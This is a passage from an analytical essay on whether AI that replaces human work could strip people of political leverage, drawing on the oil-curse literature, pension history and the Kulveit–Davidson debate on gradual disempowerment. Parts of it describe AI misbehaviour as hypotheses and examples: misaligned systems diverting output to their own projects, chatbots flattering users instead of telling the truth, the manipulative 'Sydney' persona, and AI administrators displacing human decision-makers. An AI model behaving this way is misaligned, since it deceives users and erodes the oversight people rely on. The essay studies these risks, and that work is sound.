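Myerson worries about a less extreme change. In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscles while electric communication helped people process information, so the large organisations of the twentieth century needed many educated people to run them. He thinks this growing middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI does their work more cheaply, a small number of people could direct even larger companies and government departments.

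Officials can refuse an illegal order or tell the press about it, so a plot that needs fewer of them is generally easier to carry out. If rigging an election takes the help of 50 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them help is about 0.5%. If it takes only five, the chance is 59%. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, rejects the idea that even AGI would produce a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, some officials will keep the power to refuse.

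Myerson (2024), in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, argues that successful states maintain a working relationship between local and national politics, and he wants to protect national democracy by strengthening local government. National leaders need loyal agents, but they also need investment from people with local roots, who will invest only if they trust the state to protect them. This gives leaders a reason to respect local interests. That reason would be weaker if most valuable investment came from a few giant AI companies. But a data centre needs land, water and electricity, so a town that could refuse permission would still have some bargaining power.

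AI could also make governments more accountable. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes one future in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, and another in which the state uses it to watch everyone. Better-informed voters would help protect people from neglect, provided that elections still decided who governed.

### Pensioners and disabled people

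The premise that institutions serve people because they need their work is false in its simplest form, since governments spend heavily on people who will never work again. On average, OECD countries spend about 8% of national output on public pensions and less than 5% on schools and universities. They also support people whose disabilities have always prevented them from working. A government interested only in revenue would spend heavily on children and almost nothing on the old, because in the model someone who will never work again has a productivity of zero and would receive nothing.

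Defenders of the premise can answer that pensioners vote. In the American presidential election of 2020, about three-quarters of people aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. This is reassuring about AI, because the people it replaced would also have votes, and there would be many more of them. But today's pensioners live off taxes paid by a large working population. If a few companies paid for everyone else, each would have much more to gain from weakening voters' power than any one worker does now.

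Votes also cannot fully explain why states pay pensions. The economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990, and reported in 2004 that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as otherwise similar democracies. The dictators may have been buying off discontent, as imperial Germany did, or they may have shared the common belief that the old deserve support.

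States may also support retired people because of their past work. Many people regard a pension as delayed pay, and a government that stopped paying it would alarm the workers who were still contributing. The need to reassure workers would disappear once there were none left. People who lost their jobs to AI mid-career could still say that the state owed them something for their contributions, but their children could not if they had never worked.

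Pensioners and disabled people also have relatives who work, pay taxes and would be angry if the state neglected them. This may best explain why a self-interested state would support people who have been severely disabled since birth, because few of them can organise or threaten anyone. If AI replaced their relatives' work too, the relatives would still care and might still vote, but they could no longer threaten to strike.

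The history of Willowbrook, a state institution in New York for people with intellectual disabilities, supports both sides. It had room for about 4,000 residents, but by the late 1960s more than 6,000 lived there, many of them dirty, unclothed and unattended. New York could easily have afforded better. After a television report exposed the conditions in 1972, parents sued, and in 1975 the state agreed in a settlement to make large improvements. Willowbrook closed in 1987.

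For years, a rich democracy neglected Willowbrook's residents, who had no leverage of their own, as the premise would predict. But the state had no more need for their work in 1975 than in 1965, and their treatment improved because parents, journalists and judges acted for them. People replaced by AI could speak for themselves, a large advantage over Willowbrook's residents, but they would also need courts and a press that the government could not ignore.

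### How far generosity could go

The spending model can also include concern for others. Suppose a government values each dollar it spends on its people at 50 cents, apart from any tax it gets back. After AI reduces their productivity, it would spend 4 instead of 1. To spend 12 without a floor, it would have to value each dollar at about 71 cents. Moderate generosity therefore raises spending but does not fully replace the floor.

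Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much governments will spend on people who have almost no power over them. According to the OECD, the main donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in aid in 2024. This figure may overstate their generosity, because governments also use aid to win influence and trade. But it may understate what they would do for their own citizens, since most people care more about their compatriots.

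Even this small share could be enough if AI made a country extremely rich. American output is about $85,000 per person, and 0.33% of that is $280. If output grew a hundredfold and necessities became no more expensive, the same share would give everyone about $28,000 a year. After tenfold growth it would give them $2,800, which is far too little to live on in the United States.

Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable after they had lost their power. But they argue that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and note that international tensions have risen even though the world has never been richer. The history of foreign aid gives their warning some support. Donor countries gave about 0.5% of their income in the early 1960s, when they were much poorer, and the share has since fallen. Total aid has still grown, because donors' incomes grew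 faster than the share fell. Citizens who depended on similar generosity from the people who owned the machines would need the owners' incomes to grow faster than the share they gave fell.

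## What oil-rich states show

Some countries' governments already get most of their money from oil instead of from their people's work, so their record is the main evidence for Drago and Laine's prediction of neglect. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because they depend on rent, the part of a resource's price that exceeds the cost of producing it. The resource curse is the claim that resource wealth tends to make a country's government or economy worse. After hundreds of studies, political scientists still disagree about how general the curse is, and some doubt that it exists.

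### How oil could keep a ruler in power

Suppose a government needs $10 billion a year. If it taxes ten million people $1,000 each, they have a reason to ask where the money goes and to demand a say in spending it. If it sells oil instead, it can tax nobody and use some of the revenue to buy off critics. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, calls this the rentier effect. He adds that oil revenue can pay for police and soldiers who suppress protest, and that oil can make a country rich without the social changes that tend to produce democracy.

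Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming generally produces little rent, employs many people and pays private farmers instead of the state.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed later evidence, including a field experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored officials more closely after a treatment that involved taxes, but not after one that involved a windfall. This directly supports the link between taxes and accountability, though watching a local official is much easier than winning free elections. John Waterbury, a political scientist who studied the Middle East, thought that heavy taxes there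 had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

### The dispute over whether the curse exists

Countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that nobody has measured. Saudi Arabia, for example, might be a monarchy even without oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compares each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. In 8 of the 53 resource-reliant countries it examines, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose. In 19 it tended to rise, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo conclude that resources do not promote authoritarian rule and may even be a blessing.

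Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that a resource curse could not have been visible for most of those two centuries. No country produced even $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large international companies also kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

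A reanalysis of Haber and Menaldo's data found that countries with and without oil democratized at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without oil democratized at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

They also objected to comparing a country only with its own past. Suppose the average democracy score rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 in oil states and from 40 to 70 in other countries. The oil states have gained only half as much as the others, but comparing them only with their own past would show just that they became more democratic, which could make oil look like a blessing.

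The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In one of Andersen and Ross's estimates, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the curse began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They think both figures are too low because the figures average autocracies together with democracies, where oil may have no effect. They also admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

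### A global curse or a regional one

Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates of the link between oil and democracy from 29 studies. Worldwide, the link was negative and too large to dismiss, but it varied considerably between regions and with countries' institutions. He also found signs that oil may harm democracy indirectly by worsening education, which is roughly what Drago and Laine would expect from a government that does not need skilled workers.

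Latin America is an exception to this pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation is that rich people in very unequal countries fear democracy because voters might take their property. Oil income gives voters something else to spend, so the rich have less to fear. This would offer little reassurance if AI companies became the main source of income, because voters could then get that income only by taxing the rich.

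Benjamin Smith and David Waldner go further and argue that scholars have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a global curse. This is plausible because Andersen and Ross's simplest comparison follows eleven countries that were already significant oil producers in 1960, and six of them lie on the Persian Gulf. Oil may even affect which countries exist. Britain protected several small Gulf monarchies that larger neighbours might otherwise have absorbed, and each now appears in the data as a separate oil-rich autocracy.

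But the Gulf states don't account for the whole pattern. Ross notes in his review that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico, a group that includes Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Russia, made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008. The evidence therefore supports an oil curse on autocracies since about 1980, probably strongest in the Middle East, but not a law that applies to every country and period.

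### When oil discoveries or production decline

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) studied individual countries instead of averages. It compared each country with a weighted mix of others that had not had the same experience with oil. India's mix was 52% Japan and 43% Costa Rica, with small shares of other countries. Each mix had to match the country's level of democracy before the year in which its oil discoveries peaked, so a later gap might be due to oil.

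In the 12 countries whose twins matched well enough, democracy after the peak was on average 8% lower than in the twins. Twenty-five years after the peak, Cameroon scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its twin scored about 5. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change.

Drago and Laine cite this as evidence that most states become less democratic after discovering oil, but the study mainly concerns the peak of discoveries, which can come long after the first one. Two countries are also a small basis for the claim that democracy gives protection. Malaysia, which had also been fairly democratic, might have been a third, but Masi and Ricciuti could not build a good twin for it. Some of the twins they did build are questionable. Brazil's was 83% Portugal, which overthrew its dictatorship in 1974, a year before Brazil's discoveries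 peaked. When Portugal is left out of the twin, oil seems to have made Brazil more democratic.

If oil money keeps rulers in power, their hold on power should weaken as that money declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this in 36 countries where production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic, after allowing for the general trend among oil producers. After 15 years, the average gain in democracy was about 9 points out of 100, and about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980.

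Government revenue fell by about 10% of national output in the first ten years, and protests for democracy became more common, as the rentier theory predicts. Some of the gains in democracy must have other causes. Hungary's gain was among the largest, presumably because communism collapsed. The result held when Andersen and colleagues removed 13 countries where a coup, a war or another event had coincided with the peak.

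The Republic of the Congo's record on democracy looks different depending on which countries it is compared with. Its oil discoveries peaked in 1984 and its production in 1998. In the decade after 1998, it made one of the largest gains in democracy relative to other oil producers, but it was much less democratic than its twin in Masi and Ricciuti's study. Both results can be true because oil producers as a group were far less democratic than other countries.

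### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

A ruler whom nobody can remove may still treat people well. In Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, the main puzzle is why some oil-rich rulers do this and others do not. They begin with two countries in which one man held power for decades from the 1970s:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly resource rents per person, 1995–2014** | Slightly over $8,000 | Slightly over $8,000 |
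| **Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971** | 159 | 263 |
| **Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010** | 9 | 109 |
| **Regional average, 2010** | 32 | 89 |

In 2010 a child in Equatorial Guinea was about twelve times as likely to die in childhood as a child in Oman. The comparison is not quite fair, because Oman has exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's large fields started producing only in the 1990s. But in 2010, after some fifteen years of oil wealth, Equatorial Guinea's child mortality was above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

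Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced organised rebels who wanted to overthrow them, and they used schools and clinics to win over the rebels' potential supporters. An oil-rich ruler can afford to do this and fight the rebels at the same time, whereas a poor one may have to choose. Separatists should not have the same effect, because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

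A test of the idea used data from around the world. In the 15 years after a threat to seize the central government began, secondary-school enrolment in oil-rich states was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states without such a threat. The test found no similar benefit from separatist threats, or in states without oil. The results for primary schools were mixed.

This supports the view that rulers look after people when they need something from them, but Oman's rulers needed obedience rather than work. Drago and Laine expect AI to make revolt hopeless, and doubt that concessions last once a threat has passed. Oman's concessions did last, and child mortality kept falling for more than three decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to survive because cutting them would give opponents a cause to unite around.

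Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates come even closer to not needing their citizens' work. Between 80% and 90% of employed citizens have government jobs, and foreigners do most of the other work. The economies depend on these foreigners, yet the states treat citizens far better. Foreign workers gain little from being needed, because an employer can replace any one of them and the state can deport those who protest. This fits the idea that people's leverage depends on how easily an institution can replace them, but contradicts the simpler claim that states look after whoever does the work.

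### Norway, Guyana and the timing of democracy

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil in the late 1960s. It had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press, so the money went to governments that voters could remove. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But the state still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. Norway therefore shows that voters can control a very large rent while they have leverage as workers and taxpayers, but not whether they would keep control without it.

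Windfall revenue does some harm even in established democracies. Ross's review describes seven studies of local government in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, all of which found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% rise in federal transfers was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found, and with less educated candidates for mayor.

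Guyana is a test of what happens in a weaker democracy. ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits off its coast in 2015. In December 2018 the government lost a vote of no confidence. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it for more than a year. It lost the election in March 2020 and took five months to concede. Oil had started to flow a few months before the election, so the winner could expect to control far more money than any earlier government.

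Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, nevertheless doubt that oil was the main cause. Guyanese vote largely along ethnic lines, and the party list with the most votes takes the presidency, so the losing side fears being shut out of power altogether. The governing party had rigged elections long before anyone found oil. A former auditor general told Swenson and Schmoll that the problem would have been the same without oil.

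They also looked for the usual signs of a rentier state. Police spending had grown more slowly than the national budget, and the share of workers in government jobs had risen only from 22% in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021. The jobs data are weak evidence because they end little more than a year after oil production began. Since then the national budget has more than quadrupled. In 2024 the government announced free university tuition, lower electricity bills and a cash grant, and in 2025 it won re-election with a larger majority. A party that promised ordinary people more of the oil money came second. So far, Guyana's politicians seem to be spending oil money to win votes, which may entrench them but is the opposite of neglecting the public.

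Swenson and Schmoll are also sceptical of rules meant to keep politicians away from the money. Guyana created an oil fund with strict spending limits in 2019, but a new government rewrote the law two years later and raised the limits again in 2024.

The histories of Norway, India, Colombia and Botswana suggest that it helps to be democratic before the money arrives. Botswana was already a democracy when it found large diamond deposits in 1967. But Ahmadov's results suggest that a country's wider economic and political institutions matter more than whether its previous government was democratic. Elections alone may protect people less than the courts, press and civil service that Norway also had.

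### How AI income would differ from oil

AI differs from oil in ways that could make a curse weaker or stronger:

| | Oil in a typical rentier state | AI | Effect on the curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the income** | The state | Mostly private companies | Weaker |
| **Who governs** | Often an autocrat | In many rich countries, an established democracy | Weaker |
| **Who else can supply it** | Only places with oil in the ground | Rivals who learn the same methods, and anyone who downloads a free model | Weaker |
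| **Soldiers and officials** | The ruler still needs them | AI may replace many of them | Stronger |
| **How long it lasts** | Until it runs out or loses its buyers | Indefinitely, and it may keep improving | Stronger |
| **Other people's work** | Mostly keeps its value | May lose much of its value | Stronger |

AI today resembles oil before the 1970s in its ownership. Private companies kept most of the rent from oil then, and Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of a curse in that period. Ross's review also cites Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who studied five oil-rich former Soviet republics and concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

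Private ownership carries a different danger, that owners will use their profits to influence politicians. *Rent Protection and Political Corruption* (James and Rivera, 2019) models a company that extracts a resource and pays a politician, legally or illegally, to lower its taxes. The more valuable the resource, the more the company pays. An AI company with enormous profits would have the same incentive. Ownership can also change quickly, as it did when governments took over their oil industries within about a decade. A government that nationalised AI to share the income would also acquire the kind of revenue that has kept autocrats in power, so it would matter a great deal who could remove that government.

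Competition could shrink the rent. Suppose a task costs 10 cents in computing. A single supplier that charges 90 cents earns 80 cents of rent. If rivals push the price to 12 cents, only 2 cents of rent remain and the customer keeps the other 78. A free model that is nearly as good would also limit what anyone can charge for a better one. AI could then resemble wheat more than oil, with many producers and small margins. The rent might instead go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as advanced chips, electricity or land.

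Most countries also have no leading AI company. If foreign AI systems replaced their workers, their governments would lose income tax and gain little in return. These governments would be short of money, whereas a rentier state has plenty and little need to tax anyone, so the record of oil states is almost no help in predicting what would happen to them.

Even the richest oil-funded autocrats must buy the loyalty of their soldiers and officials, but an autocrat who could replace those people with AI would not have to. Income from AI might also never shrink, whereas oil income can be expected to shrink eventually. If Andersen and colleagues are right that declining oil production has weakened rulers, an AI-funded autocrat might never be weakened in this way.

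The most important difference is the loss of value in other people's work, which oil states have not experienced. Oil gives a government new income, but a teacher or mechanic can usually produce as much as before. In the simple model of public spending, a government with enough money spent less on its people because their productivity fell, not because it had new income. The history of oil is therefore much stronger evidence about what happens when a state stops depending on people's taxes than about what happens when it stops gaining from their skills.

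### What kind of curse to expect

Resources do not corrupt every government. Norway and Botswana kept their democracies, and Haber and Menaldo were right that oil did not generally make countries less democratic over the long run.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that rents help whoever is already in power. They have kept autocrats in power since governments took control of the oil, and local windfalls have helped elected politicians win reelection. According to Ross's review, Kevin Morrison found that non-tax revenue made both autocracies and democracies more stable. Autocracies used it for social spending, while democracies used it to cut taxes on elites.

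For AI, this suggests that an autocracy that can direct its AI companies and take their profits will become harder to change. An established democracy with private, competing AI companies faces less risk from the same process, at least while its people still work.

An entrenched government can treat its people well or badly, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show, where rulers stayed in power for decades. Drago and Laine's warning sign is a budget that looks like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, but those two countries are governed so differently that such a budget would not show how a government will treat people. A clearer sign of danger would be a leader gaining the power to spend AI income without parliament's consent, even if that income were still a small part of the budget.

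## Whether competition leaves anyone free to choose otherwise

A government or company that no longer needed people's work could still choose to look after them. The third premise of the argument is that competition would prevent this, because anyone who kept relying on people would lose to rivals who did not. Kulveit and colleagues argue this most fully in their account of gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step. They think this could happen to everyone, including today's rich and powerful. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and political power at the research organisation Forethought, thinks it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power.

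### What people supply today

According to Kulveit and colleagues, these three systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems cannot run without people. The researchers think the second reason may matter more but is easy to overlook, because every society so far has depended on people to run these systems.

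| | What people supply | What could replace it | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Most of the work and most of the spending | AI workers, and purchases by firms and AI systems | Influence over what the economy produces |
| **State** | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Taxes on AI companies, automated forces and AI administrators | The power to withhold any of these |
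| **Culture** | The minds that create, spread and remember ideas | AI that writes, recommends and reads | A limit on how harmful an idea can become |

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so firms mostly produce what people want to buy. If wages disappeared, people might still get richer while directing a much smaller share of spending. Suppose people direct all the spending in a $100 economy, and later direct $200 in a $10,000 economy. They are twice as rich but direct only 2% of the total, and the rest might go to computing that serves no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

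In culture, an idea that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them. The Shakers, an American religious sect, required celibacy, and their numbers fell from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful today. If AI systems could pass ideas to one another, an idea that was bad for people might keep spreading without needing people to hold it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. Sydney also spread because people found it fascinating, so the example is little evidence of how ideas would spread without a human audience.

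In government, AI could weaken people's influence even if elections continued. Politicians might ask AI systems what the law is, which laws to pass and how to word them, until few citizens could understand the resulting laws. Rulers would also have reason to prefer AI administrators, because human officials take bribes, build their own power and sometimes refuse orders.

### How a loss in one place could spread

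We usually expect governments to regulate companies and public opinion to restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state replaced lost wages with payments, people would come to depend on the state when it no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit has complained that specialists each expect a solution to come from a field they know less well.

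Davidson asks why the connections between the three systems would not instead keep them serving people, since all three start out doing so reasonably well. The answer depends on how strong the connections are. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every loss causes a further loss half as large somewhere else. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 points. If each further loss is nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total is 100, and if it is just as large, the losses never stop. Mutual reinforcement therefore makes a loss worse, but people lose all their influence only if the connections are very strong. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong they are.

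### What happens to those who hold back

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to become uncompetitive, and states that rely on people for defence or administration to fall behind. How soon this would happen depends on how much of an advantage their rivals gain, since a practice that offers only a small advantage can take many decades to spread through an industry.

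The advantage of removing people from decisions can be much smaller than the advantage of using AI. Suppose a company's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a manager needs six minutes to review each one. Reviewing all of them takes 100 hours a day, or about 13 managers. Reviewing only the ten largest takes one hour, and hardly any competitor could gain an advantage by skipping that hour. This oversight might still fail if the manager came to approve whatever the AI proposed. In share trading or air defence, where seconds can matter, even one review might be too slow.

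Competition also eliminates states much less often than it eliminates firms. North Korea's economy is far less productive than South Korea's, but its government has survived for almost eighty years. A state that kept people in charge and grew more slowly might lose influence without disappearing. Its leaders could still abandon their restraint because they feared a stronger rival, and this fear probably puts more pressure on governments than the actual risk of conquest.

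### Whether everyone would lose control

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in this way. But he doubts that everyone would lose power if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what the people in charge of it intended.

Davidson first argues that if AI did all the work, people would lose their wages but would still own the AI and receive the income. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make more copies until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything left over. He also sees no reason why competition would force owners to give property to AI, since an owner can keep the profits from a business that an AI runs unsupervised.

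Kulveit replies that owners need a state that enforces their rights, and that people may not control income collected in their name. Britain's tax office, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. Even if Davidson is right and ownership is secure, he acknowledges that the income would go to the small fraction of people who own a lot of capital.

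Davidson expects people with money to decide what culture sells. He thinks people will see that those who spend their lives on addictive content do badly, and will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He points to anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with little money, that influence American politics and even Elon Musk's views. Davidson answers that people will own the AI that produces culture. That may not help much, because a company can make money from content that is bad for its audience, as the popularity of flattering chatbots suggests.

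Davidson and Kulveit disagree most about the state. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control, because there are only dozens of them, they badly want to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. Kulveit thinks the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than controls it. AI systems in government would have to be loyal either to the institution or to particular people. In the first case, he expects officials to end up approving decisions that no human had really made. In the second, a president could become a dictator, which other officials and citizens would resist.

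Davidson asks why leaders would not notice the first outcome approaching and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's comparison with the British monarchy does not settle this. Kings lost their power while keeping their titles, but they noticed and fought back. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled the country. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, though it does show that rulers can see the danger and still lose power.

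One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough rulers made this bargain, the others might have to make it too or fall behind before the hundred years were over.

Davidson also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold decisions from a well-aligned AI that would make them better. Kulveit again asks in response whom the AI is aligned to. Anyone who shares Pettit's view of freedom would add that people should be able to take the decisions back.

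Finally, Davidson argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears. A coup may become obvious only when it is too late to stop, whereas a slow loss of influence gives people time to study it and get help from better AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would become less able to respond as the problem grew, because strikes, protests and votes would count for less. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments neglect slow problems in favour of visible crises until they lose the experts who could have solved them. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a model rather than real governments.

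Governments have a mixed record on slow problems. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to cut them in 1987. Governments have also known about global warming for decades, but carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising. The ozone problem was easier to address partly because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were affordable.

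Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit believes people could lose control even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved of, but he agrees that they would not if AI carried out something like the considered wishes of all humanity. Davidson thinks the first, weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger. He guesses that, if researchers solved alignment, the disempowerment of everyone would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Researchers may not achieve even the weaker kind. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

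### Davidson's strongest version of the argument

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing story in which everyone does lose control. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The AI systems do not try to seize power, but they are somewhat misaligned and divert part of what they produce to worthless projects of their own. People use the systems anyway because they are so productive.

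An example shows why an owner might accept this. Two people each start with $1 million. One uses only AI that she trusts completely, and her wealth grows by 5% a year. The other uses AI that could grow his wealth by 15% a year but diverts a third of that growth, leaving him with 10%. After 30 years, she has $4.3 million and he has $17.4 million. His AI has spent another $8.2 million on its own projects, which benefit nobody, and the amount it diverts grows each year.

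In Davidson's story, people then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that the AI's projects are as worthwhile as their own, and others stop caring about the distant future. Few customers want an AI that tells them they are making a mistake, so companies stop selling one. Hundreds of elites might stop the process, but they distrust one another and are not in danger of dying, so none has a strong personal reason to act.

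Davidson then asks whether the story could work even if researchers had solved alignment. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but not offer it, because customers prefer flattery and truthful AI would make the companies look bad. A minority who insisted on the truth could keep their own wealth but might control less than 1% of the total. Davidson finds this version more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely, because companies need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check its work, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

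This version is useful because it can hold even if leaders aren't stupid. It requires many leaders, a large reward for using untrustworthy AI, and no way to make a reliable agreement. If any of these conditions fails, Davidson's original expectation of concentrated power is more plausible.

### When a pact can hold

Davidson thinks leaders could agree to stay in control because they will deal with one another repeatedly. A simple game shows when that would work. Each year, two states decide whether to keep a pact that leaves people in charge of military and government AI, or to break it for an advantage. Their payoffs are:

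| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A breaks the pact** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If the states play only once, breaking the pact is a dominant strategy. If they expect to keep playing indefinitely, each can threaten never to cooperate again after a betrayal. Let δ be the value today of one point next year. A state that keeps the pact gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A state that breaks it gets 5 now and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the pact is at least as good if δ ≥ 0.5, meaning each state values a point next year at least half as much as a point now.

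If δ is 0.8, a state gets 15 from keeping the pact and 9 from breaking it. If δ is 0.3, it gets about 4.3 from keeping the pact and about 5.4 from breaking it. Patience makes the pact possible but does not guarantee it, because a state that expects its rival to break the pact still does best by breaking it too.

Four other things affect whether the pact can hold. The table changes one at a time and keeps the yearly value of δ at 0.8:

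| | The pact can hold | The pact fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from breaking it** | Up to 11 | More than 11 |
| **Years before the rival notices** | Up to 3 | 4 or more |
| **Years between rounds** | Up to 3 | 4 or more |
| **Number of states** | Up to 10 | 11 or more |

The second row assumes that a state gets 5 points every year until its rival notices the betrayal. The last row assumes that each of the other states has a 5% chance a year of leaving for its own reasons, and that the pact collapses if any of them does. Changing these invented numbers would change the exact limits, but a pact would still be easier to keep when few states belong to it, cheating gains them little, they can detect cheating quickly and they deal with one another often.

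If a single betrayal could win permanently, a state would do better by breaking the pact however patient it was, because it would get 5 points every year for ever with no fear of retaliation. The game therefore supports Davidson only if a state could not gain a permanent lead by removing people from its army or its AI research.

The states also have to agree on terms. One of Kulveit's co-authors points out that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. The state with the better AI might want an agreement that preserves its lead, while the other might accept only equality. They could fail to reach an agreement even if both preferred any agreement to none.

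### Two promises made in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union made two arms agreements in the spring of 1972. They largely kept one, while the Soviet Union secretly broke the other on an enormous scale.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, and a later agreement reduced this to one. Each country could observe the other's large radars and launchers by satellite, the treaty prohibited interference with the satellites, and a joint commission met regularly to discuss complaints. In 1983 the United States used satellites to find a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

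The Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and stockpiling germ weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

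The same two rivals signed both agreements within about seven weeks, so neither the number of states nor their patience explains the difference. Verification probably explains much of it, since satellites can photograph a radar but not what is growing inside a laboratory. The gains from cheating also differed. Missile defences were expensive, and an enemy could overwhelm them by building more missiles. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and expected little military benefit from germs. Competition did not force the United States to match the Soviet programme, though it might have if the United States had known the programme's size.

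AI resembles both cases. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, so states could probably check a limit on computing power. A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions is more like the ban on germ weapons. No satellite can show whether an officer considered a target carefully or just pressed a button, and a programmer could remove the officer's approval from the software in an afternoon. AI might help with inspections, but Davidson notes that each country would first need to trust the other's AI inspector. That would require examining how the rival had built it, and the rival might refuse.

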